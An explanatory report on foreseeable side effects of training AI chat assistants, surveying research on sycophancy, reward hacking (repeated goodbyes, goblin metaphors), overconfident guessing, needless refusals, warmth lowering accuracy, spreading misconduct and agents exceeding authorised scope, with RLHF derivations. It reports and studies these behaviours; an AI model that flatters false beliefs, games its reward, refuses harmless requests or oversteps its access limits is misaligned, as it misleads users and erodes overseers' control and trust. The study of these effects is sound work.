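# Foreseeable side effects of trained AI systems and how developers should account for them

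## What is a foreseeable side effect of a trained AI system?

A side effect of a trained AI system is a result of how its developers trained or released it that was neither their goal nor a means they chose to reach it. It is foreseeable if a competent developer would have expected it, given what was known at the time. For example, a chat assistant trained on users' approval may start to flatter them. One that gains marks for right answers but loses none for wrong ones may guess with confidence. A warm companion that is available at any hour may harm people who are already in a fragile state.

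### How developers train a chat assistant

A chat assistant begins as a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its knowledge and fluency, but no consistent way of answering people. It learns that in two further stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines both, and was published after the company withdrew an overly agreeable update to its model GPT-4o that April. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example responses written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer's software rates them and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

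The rating is the reward signal, and a commercial developer uses several at once. OpenAI says its considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, so a developer who adds a signal or raises the weight of an existing one changes what training favours overall, and may reduce the influence of the unchanged signals.

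Software can check some of these qualities directly, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Others depend on human opinion, and no company can ask a person about every response a model writes in training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgements and use its predictions as the score. When the judgements are people's choices between responses, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, thumbs-up clicks are a proxy for satisfaction, which is itself a loose guide to whether an answer helped the user.

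### One change to the reward, five kinds of effect

Suppose a team wants users to be more satisfied with its assistant. It trains a reward model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from past conversations and adds the new score to the existing reward signals. Satisfaction rises, but the assistant also agrees more often with users' false beliefs. If someone writes that they plan to take leftover antibiotics for a cold, the assistant now calls the plan sensible, whereas it used to explain that antibiotics do nothing against a cold.

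Researchers call this sycophancy. Many also use the word for flattery and uncritical validation, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a narrower definition that fits the example. It considers only prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and measures how strongly the model's answers endorse that belief on average. If a model gets a fact wrong when the user hasn't hinted at an opinion, the error doesn't count as sycophancy. This definition is practical because the team can give the same prompts to the old and new versions of the model and compare the results.

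The effects of the team's decision fall into five kinds.

| Kind of effect | Test | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The developer acts in order to bring it about | Users are more satisfied |
| Means | The developer chose it as a route to the goal, and the goal would suffer without it | Answers become clearer and friendlier |
| Foreseen side effect | The developer expected it, but it was neither goal nor chosen means | More agreement with false beliefs, after a colleague had warned of it |
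| Foreseeable but overlooked effect | The developer did not expect it, though a competent one would have | The same agreement, in a team where nobody raised the matter |
| Unforeseeable effect | Nothing known at the time pointed to it | A fondness for some odd word that popular answers happened to contain |

The third and fourth rows describe the same behaviour and differ only in the team's state of mind, but people in the same company can foresee different things. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April 2025 update, yet its release process included no evaluation that tracked it. Some employees evidently foresaw this kind of effect, while the people who approved the launch had no measurement of it. Whether "the developer" foresaw it therefore depends partly on whether the employees who knew of the risk had told the people who approved the launch.

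A team at Meta made a change very close to the imagined one, and most of the table comes from its results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They chose it over the thumbs-up because it correlated more strongly with users still being active in their second week. They describe it as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. Users attach this heart to only about one message in a thousand.

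The team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, but the weight on predicted Love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team then compared the versions in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product, with at least a million prompts for each version. With a weight of 0.1, Love reactions rose by 9.7% and the average helpfulness score fell by about 4%. With a weight of 0.3, Love reactions rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by about 16%.

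A more cheerful tone was the means of earning more hearts. The team had seen that users gave hearts to encouraging messages, and expected the new reward to be useful mainly for tone and style. A weaker habit of refusing harmful requests was a foreseen side effect. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so proper refusals sometimes scored badly. The team noticed this, tried with little success to filter such examples out of the data, and relied on the separate safety reward to preserve refusals. Safety violations on the team's test prompts still rose modestly, from 11.4% to 12.8% and 12.7% in the two altered versions, in the direction the team had expected.

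The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the heavily weighted version, which sometimes repeated goodbyes turn after turn to a user who was not leaving. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Han and colleagues use that figure to explain a behavior they had already observed, which suggests that nobody had looked for it beforehand. If so, the goodbyes belong in the fourth row.

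The Love reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the messages that received hearts included factual answers that users perceived as correct. A user who holds a false belief will often think an answer is correct if it confirms that belief. A developer who knew these facts would have reason to expect sycophancy before training began.

The best recent candidate for the last row comes from OpenAI's models, which from GPT-5.1 onwards increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins.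 During training, however, the habit also grew in samples without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate.

Whether a side effect was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Nobody could have predicted that a reward for playfulness would make a model talk about goblins, but a developer might well have predicted that it would favour some verbal tic, and that the tic would spread beyond the contexts where it was rewarded. The useful description is the most general one that would still have let a team design a test. Foreseeability also changes over time. Since OpenAI published its account of the goblins in April 2026, other developers can hardly claim to be surprised when a rewarded style shows up in unrelated answers.

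### The developer's aims and the system's

The table sorts effects by the developer's aims. The trained system can be the subject of the same questions, and the answers may differ.

Developers have plans, and one can ask them why they did something. A trained model is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. It has aims at most in the thin sense that training made some responses more likely because they raised the reward, which does not require consciousness or desire. In the running example, the team expected clearer answers to bring in the thumbs-up clicks. It neither wanted the assistant to agree with false beliefs nor counted on it, so the agreement is a side effect for the team. But if users click more often when the assistant agrees with them, agreement is one of the ways the system earns its reward, and the reward would fall without it. That makes agreement much more like a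 means for the system.

Conversely, a developer can intend an effect that training never favoured. For example, a company might write a flirtatious persona into the assistant's standing instructions because it hopes that lonely users will become attached and come back more often. The company intends that attachment even if no reward in training favoured it. A developer's intentions, good or bad, and what its system was optimised to do therefore have to be judged on separate evidence.

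Harm from users' bad intentions is a separate category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks and sorts them largely by who, if anyone, is at fault. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system produces an output without knowing that it would cause harm. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

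The person with the cold is not misusing the system, and is the one the bad answer harms. Whether that answer counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on whether the system "knows" that antibiotics do not work on colds, and Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to cover even an instinctive bias picked up in training. Their definitions refer to what the developer intended but not to what the developer expected. A foreseen side effect can therefore be either misalignment or a mistake, and has no category of its own.

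### The vase and the older meaning of "side effect"

"Side effect" already had a technical meaning in AI research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that is the fastest route. A side effect in this sense is a disturbance that an agent causes in its surroundings because its objective leaves them out. The paper treats reward hacking as a separate problem, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision.

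The vase differs from the antibiotics in that breaking it earned the robot no reward, so the robot would have done just as well with an unbreakable vase. Agreeing with the user does earn reward. By the standards of Amodei and colleagues, the running example is therefore closer to reward hacking than to the vase, although from the developer's side it is plainly an unwanted by-product.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats a foreseen side effect as the easy case. A designer who worries in advance that a robot will break a vase can simply penalise breaking it, but there are too many possible side effects of this kind to list. Treating foreseen side effects as easy seems optimistic for chat assistants. Meta's team knew that its new reward discouraged proper refusals and already included a safety reward in training, but the violation rate still rose.

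### Ashton's objection to the label

In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022), Hal Ashton, a computer scientist at University College London, objects that AI researchers adopted the term "side effect" but left its meaning vague. He argues that when researchers mean different things by the term, one group's remedy may not work on another group's problem. He also argues that because people do not intend side effects, anyone who calls a harm a side effect tacitly lowers the responsibility for it without arguing that it should be lower.

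Ashton's definition starts from medicine, where a side effect is a reaction secondary to the intended therapeutic one, so identifying it requires knowing what the treatment was for. For an algorithm, the intended outcomes are those its policy is meant to bring about, plus every intermediate outcome that the policy causes and that those outcomes require. The intermediate outcomes count because someone who intends an end also intends the steps it requires. Anything else the policy causes is a side effect. A harm that success depends on is therefore not a side effect, even if nobody wanted it. Ashton thinks that counting intermediate outcomes as intended is especially relevant to machine learning, where developers give a system an objective but little guidance on how to reach it.

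A person can be culpable for a harm even when it is a side effect. Ashton (2021) grades such harms with the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute for American states, which distinguishes purpose, knowledge that a result is almost certain, recklessness about a risk the person has seen, and negligence about a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. A foreseen side effect can amount to knowledge or recklessness, and an overlooked one to negligence. Ashton shows why these grades are necessary with an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He does not need the passengers to die, and two formal accounts of intention that Ashton examines do not class their murder as directly intended. Yet hardly anyone would accept the defence that the deaths were a mere side effect, and the common law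 classes such results as obliquely intended.

A definition answers the first half of the objection but not the second, because people can still use a word as an excuse after someone has defined it. It is safer to use "side effect" to describe how a harm related to someone's plan, and to argue about blame separately.

If a team knows that rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings will make it agree with users' false beliefs, the team has to decide what to change in the objective, the tests and the release decision. It also faces an older question about intention. Under the doctrine of double effect, a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect even if it would be wrong as a means. But training reinforces whatever raises the reward, and here the harm helps raise it, so it is unclear whether it still matters that nobody intended the harm.

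## Which side effects can developers foresee today?

Developers can foresee some side effects better than others. Published evidence on sycophancy goes back to 2022, while the evidence on agents that overstep their instructions is much newer and consists mostly of incident reports. Even when a team knows that an effect is common, it may not know which of its own decisions causes it, and so may correct the wrong thing.

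### Early measurements of sycophancy

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models short biographies in which a user described their beliefs and then asked a question with two possible answers. A sycophantic model picks the answer that suits the biography. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) describe the conflicting findings of this period. Perez's team found that large models already sided with the user after pre-training alone, and that RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues also found it in large base models, which have been through pre-training only, and found that training on instructions increased it. The same year, a writer known as nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and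 found little or no sycophancy.

Also in 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*). People often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer, and reward models trained on people's choices often scored one higher. These findings led to the usual explanation that raters like to hear they are right, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly and the assistant learns to agree.

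After 2023, no developer who trained a chat assistant on human preferences could reasonably be surprised by sycophancy. The explanation traces the problem to the raters and implies that correcting the reward would fix it. In late 2026, three studies gave reasons to doubt that the raters are the only cause and that correcting the reward would fully fix the problem.

### Do people's ratings reward flattery?

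Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked the ratings themselves in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They note that agreement is often correct. For example, an assistant should agree with a user who writes that antibiotics will not help a cold. The researchers therefore define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

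Their grader is a language model that first gives each claim in the user's message one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It then sorts the assistant's response into one of seven types, from a strong challenge (0 points) to explicit validation (6 points). The points form an agreeability score, which doesn't depend on whether the user was right. The label and response type together determine whether the response counts as inappropriate agreement. Calling the antibiotics plan sensible does, but agreeing with the better-informed user does not.

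To check the grader, three of the authors labelled 299 responses, then discussed their disagreements and settled their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of these responses. It also matched the labels from five experts on 92.9% of 99 further cases. Both figures show good agreement, but the first measures agreement with the authors' own judgement of when a user needs correcting.

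The team then applied the grader to three public datasets of human choices between responses. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website who compare two models' answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment uses annotators in five countries and was designed to capture a range of values. The team graded 41,783 interactions. They calculated each dataset's gap as the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

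| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims (points) | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

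The overall gaps are modest, and they include agreement with users who were right. A rater who prefers agreement with a true statement may just prefer the correct answer. In HH-RLHF, the gap shrinks from 14.5 points on valid factual claims to 3.4 on invalid moral ones, and in Community Alignment it turns negative. If raters simply enjoyed flattery, the gap should persist or grow where the user is wrong. On the stricter yes-or-no verdict, preferred responses were only slightly more likely to be inappropriate in the first two datasets, and there was almost no difference in Community Alignment.

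Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its voters preferred agreeable answers more strongly when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships than when users made valid factual claims, which looks very much like a taste for flattery. These voters also most resemble the customers who click thumbs-up in a commercial product. A developer who trains on its own users' clicks should therefore be less reassured by the overall figures than one who pays trained annotators.

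Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even if a dataset rewards agreement because the claims in it are valid, a model trained on it could learn that agreement in general earns reward. They did not train a model on the three datasets, so their audit cannot show how much of each gap would carry over to an assistant's behaviour. Optimisation can also turn a small preference in the data into a large one in the model.

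### Where in training sycophancy arises

If ratings were the main source of sycophancy, models should become sycophantic when developers start training on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for that change in three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each training stage. They tested how often each copy abandons a right answer when the user objects, how it answers the opinion questions used by Perez's team, and whether it validates people who ask for personal advice.

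Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training began. In all nine combinations of test and model family, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. On the advice test, OLMo 3 scored 52.9% as a base model, 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning, and 87.9% after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

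These results shift much of the responsibility from raters to the developers who choose the examples, but raters may still have contributed indirectly. Larger commercial models wrote many of those examples, and they could have passed on a tendency to agree from their own preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine whether this happened. Their models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and may not represent the largest commercial systems.

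Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different things under one name. They tested thirteen versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions, and recorded two quantities from the probabilities that a model gave to the options. The lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the option the user suggests, measured as a difference in log-probability:

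lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The push is how much the user's suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If the push is 2, a model with a lead of 1 switches but a model with a lead of 3 does not, although the suggestion moved both equally. The number of changed answers depends on both how firmly a model held its answers and how much weight it gives to the user.

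With this method they found that base models already deferred to a claim made in the same message as the question, and that a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. In ten such comparisons across all lineages and datasets, the direction of the effect was the same in the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases. But when the user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), base models mostly kept their answer, and every later version gave way more often than its base. The released models dropped more than half of their least firmly held correct answers.

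Naming an alternative answer had a still larger effect. In the later versions, adding "I think the answer is B" to the question changed between 12% and 52% of right answers, and saying it in reply to the model's answer changed between 61% and 100%. The training stage responsible varied with the developer's methods. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave way to a bare objection most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, the problem grew at every stage.

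The two studies conflict on how readily base models abandon right answers. In Yang and colleagues' test, base models did so at rates from 59% to 78%. The simulated users in that test went on to offer justifications and citations, and a second model graded the free-text replies, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection with no argument. The choice of models cannot explain the gap, because both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Tülu 3. It abandoned right answers 59% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test, but no more than about 20% of the time under the bare objection, even for the answers it held least firmly. Perhaps base models yield to anything that looks like evidence, and later training teaches them to yield to displeasure as well. But the two tests also used different questions and formats, so the arguments may not account for the whole difference.

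Even with that point unsettled, developers can foresee sycophancy at every stage of training, and correcting the preference reward may come too late to prevent most of it.

### Rubrics, user profiles and a warm tone

Developers can also increase sycophancy through decisions that involve no human raters. Many now have a language model score responses against a written rubric during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric for an attractive value could accidentally reward agreement. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

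The team then used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. For each value, it trained one copy on a rubric that emphasised the value and another on a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained to favour its opposite. This difference of 2.95 points had grown throughout training, from 0.34 points after ten steps. A copy trained on a neutral rubric scored 37.89%, so emphasising a value added only about two points.

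The effect was small and was found in one small model, using values that the researchers chose because they expected a problem. Twenty randomly chosen values shifted the result in both directions. The experiment is still useful to developers because the fault was visible in the rubrics. Anyone who read the social harmony rubric before training could have predicted the direction of the effect.

A larger effect came from a product decision made after training. Many assistants store facts about a user and place them before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test messages written for 953 invented people. Each message contains a claim whose validity the researchers had labelled in advance and is designed to elicit agreement. To imitate stored facts, they sent the messages to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person.

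A matching profile placed directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the match caused the increase rather than the extra text. The effect fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A long conversation with personal content but no profile also raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, while a long exchange about mathematics and science lowered it slightly.

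The people and messages were artificial, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are, but developers cannot use them to estimate how often real users would encounter the problem. Without any profile, the 14 models' rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% on the same messages, so a chat assistant does not have to have a high rate.

Tone is another product decision with a measurable downside. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 responses from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the content or facts. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and compared each with its original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

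The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets, by 4.9 points on general knowledge and 8.6 points on medical questions. The average increase was 7.43 points. It reached 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a person says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them gently, while the warm one offers sympathy and tells them they are right.

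Several checks point to warmth itself as the cause. When the researchers trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the models did about as well as before or better. The warm models kept their scores in mathematics and, with one exception, in broad knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at the usual rate. A developer who relied on those standard tests would have seen almost nothing wrong.

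This training used no raters or preference rewards, which fits the evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone can produce sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction often go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns the other. Commercial developers may use more elaborate training that avoids the problem, but since this study they have had to show that it does. The main result had been public since July 2025, when Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) posted it as a preprint titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

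### What sycophancy does to users

A developer can know that a model will flatter people without knowing whether the flattery will harm them. The best evidence on harm to ordinary users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people on average. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who is at fault, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

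The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a response that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers set up to be sycophantic or not.

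In the three experiments, participants who received the sycophantic responses felt about 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. The effects were smallest in the live conversations, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels than about imagined ones.

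Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor a label saying that an AI wrote the response changed the effect on these judgements. People who believed that a response came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Together with the *Nature* results, this means that a developer cannot fix the problem by adjusting the style of a finished answer, although training a model towards a warm style can make the problem worse.

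The participants also rated the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live experiment they were 13% more inclined to come back. A company that tracks satisfaction and return visits would therefore see an improvement. Users will probably reward sycophancy with more clicks even though it impairs their judgement.

Three limits affect how far developers can generalise from the experiments. They compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. They recorded intentions shortly after one exchange and did not follow anyone's relationships over time. They deliberately used fairly mild conflicts, so they provide little evidence about people in a crisis. They do establish that the effect is not confined to people who are already vulnerable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported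 two of the three experiments in a preprint of the same name in October 2025.

### Confident guessing and needless refusals

Developers can predict confident guessing from the way training scores answers. Suppose that training gives one mark for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 marks on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Guessing scores higher on average however small the chance is, so training favours it on every question. Kalai and colleagues made this argument about accuracy-only grading in 2025, but the principle was already familiar from multiple-choice exams that don't penalise wrong answers.

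Measurements by Yao and colleagues are consistent with the marking scheme making models overconfident. Training after the base stage made a model's typical lead over its second choice two to twenty times as large, while accuracy on three of the four question sets changed by only a few points. The released models typically put a probability of 0.89 or more on their chosen answer, well above the share of questions they got right. Other researchers had reported this loss of calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) in 2022 and 2023. These findings don't isolate the marking scheme as the cause, since the models went through many kinds of training at once.

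Overconfidence can also conceal sycophancy. A model that favors its top answer by a wider margin changes that answer less often when a user suggests a wrong one, even if it gives the suggestion as much weight as before. A team that tracks only changed answers could mistake this overconfidence for a drop in sycophancy. The model also becomes less likely to change a wrong answer when a user corrects it.

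Needless refusals come from a similar gap in the scoring. If a safety reward penalises harmful help but not refusals of harmless requests, the assistant can always avoid a penalty by refusing. It may then decline to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. By 2023 researchers had published tests made up of harmless questions containing alarming words. Meta's experiment with Love reactions produced the opposite error, too few refusals. Developers can foresee both errors and should expect that reducing one will tend to bring back the other.

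### Reward hacking that spreads and agents that exceed their scope

Reward hacking is an old problem, but in 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model that learns to hack its reward in training can go on to other kinds of misconduct. Ibrahim and colleagues point to related work by Betley and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice or insecure code can cause disturbing behaviour on unrelated subjects. The goblins in OpenAI's models were a harmless example of a trained behaviour spreading beyond the context where it was learned.

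Developers who notice that their training tasks reward cheating should expect the model to behave worse on other tasks too, and should test widely for this. The findings are little help in predicting what form the misconduct will take, so a team that tests only for the original cheat could easily miss other misconduct.

The evidence is thinnest for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and so for getting past failed commands, missing files and other obstacles. Limits on what an agent may access can also prevent it from finishing, and unless the reward distinguishes them from ordinary obstacles, training will favour getting past them too. In 2026 developers reported agents that had exceeded their authorised scope. These reports show that the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but they rarely allow a comparison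 with an otherwise identical agent that had less training in persistence, so it remains uncertain how much that training contributes.

### The record by date

The table gives the date by which each effect was public, and these dates also matter in lawsuits over harm to users. A finding from one laboratory puts other developers on notice that they should test their own models for the effect. Once the effect has been found repeatedly across many models, it is hard to justify releasing a new one without that test.

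| Effect | Choice behind it | Strength of the evidence | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with users' false beliefs | Choice of fine-tuning examples and training on preferences | Strong that it occurs; researchers dispute how much each stage adds | 2022 |
| Overconfidence and guessing | Marks for accuracy with no penalty for errors | Strong for overconfidence; the link to marking rests mainly on argument | 2022–2023 for overconfidence, 2025 for the argument |
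| Needless refusals | Safety training that attaches no cost to refusing | Well known and easy to test | 2023 |
| More factual errors, especially with sad users | Fine-tuning for a warm tone | Controlled experiments on five models, outside commercial training | July 2025 |
| Users surer of themselves and less willing to apologise | Release of a model that endorses users' conduct | Three experiments with 2,405 people; short-term intentions only | October 2025 |
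| Reward hacking that spreads to other misconduct | Training tasks that reward cheating | Experimental, but the form it takes is hard to predict | 2025 |
| More agreement when the assistant has a user profile | Placing stored personal details before the question | Consistent across 14 models, with invented users | 2026 |
| Agreement rewarded by a judge's rubric | Rubrics that define kindness as validation | Small effect in one small model | October 2026 |
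| Agents that exceed their authorised scope | Rewards for persistence and finished tasks | Incident reports; cause not isolated | 2026 |

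## How does optimisation strengthen an effect that nobody asked for?

Training strengthens some side effects, weakens others and leaves many roughly unchanged, depending on whether the behaviour tends to appear in the responses that earn the most reward. Shapira and colleagues prove this for an idealised form of RLHF, and developers can use their result to calculate how fast a side effect should grow as optimisation for reward increases.

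### How the reward changes a model's answers

Take the user who plans to treat a cold with leftover antibiotics. Suppose that before reinforcement learning the assistant agrees with the plan in 30% of its responses and corrects the user in the other 70%. The reward model gives 1 to every response that agrees and 0 to every correction. If training did nothing but maximise reward, the assistant would end up agreeing every time. Developers usually hold it back, because a reward model is only reliable for responses like those it learned from. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train the assistant to maximise

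average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. For a prompt x and a response y, π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes the KL penalty smaller, so training can move the model further from π₀ to increase reward.

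The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z

The reward for the response is r(x, y), and Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a weight that rises exponentially with its reward. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms of the formula, solve for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes

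(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_β)

Training cannot change the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_β.

In the example with β = 1, each agreeing response gets a weight of e, about 2.72, and each correction gets a weight of 1. Out of 100 responses, the 30 that agree count as 81.5 and the 70 corrections count as 70. The assistant therefore agrees about 54% of the time (81.5/151.5). This share rises to 76% at β = 2 and 90% at β = 3.

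The general result takes two more steps. Let g(y) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it doesn't. Under the optimal model, the average of g is the starting model's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting model's average of g leaves

change in the behaviour = Cov₀(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where Cov₀ is the covariance across the starting model's responses to the prompt. Since Z is always positive, the behaviour grows exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential weight. In the example the covariance at β = 1 is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36. Dividing by Z, which is 1.52, gives the increase of 24 points.

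The formula doesn't include what the developer wanted or why the behaviour and the reward are correlated. Agreement's share grows whether it earns reward directly or is just common in friendly responses that earn reward for their tone.

Only the product of β and the reward matters, so a reward gap of 3 at β = 1 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 3. Papers also differ in notation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the weight as exp(r/λ), so a larger λ means less pressure.

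### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can apply the same kind of pressure without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Suppose every agreeing response scores above every correction. The user then sees a correction only if all N responses are corrections, which happens with probability 0.7^N. The user sees agreement the rest of the time, with probability 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51% for N = 2, 76% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8. Choosing the best of four responses raises agreement as much in this example as training at β = 2.

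Shapira and colleagues again express the general case as a covariance:

change in the behaviour = N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the response in question. It depends only on rank, so the size of the reward gap does not affect selection. If every agreeing response outscored every correction by only 0.01, training at β = 3 would raise agreement from 30% to about 31%, but best-of-4 would still raise it to 76%. Real scores vary enough that such a tiny gap would seldom separate the two groups so cleanly, but a small, consistent advantage is still more dangerous under selection than it looks from the average scores.

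### Pressure is selective

The table applies the training formula to behaviours that differ in how common they are at the start and how much reward they earn or lose.

| Behaviour | Before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, earns 1 extra | 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| Common, earns 0.4 extra | 30% | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| Common, no effect on reward | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
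| Common, costs 1 | 30% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Rare, earns 1 extra | 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |

No amount of optimisation changes an effect that is unrelated to the reward, and optimisation shrinks an effect that lowers the reward. A developer with a list of possible side effects therefore has no good reason to fear that more training will make all of them worse.

The last row needs more care than Shapira and colleagues give it. They point out that the increase is close to zero if the starting model hardly ever endorses a false belief. That is true in percentage points at low pressure, but optimisation multiplies the odds of rare and common behaviours by the same factor, so with enough pressure a rare behaviour can become dominant.

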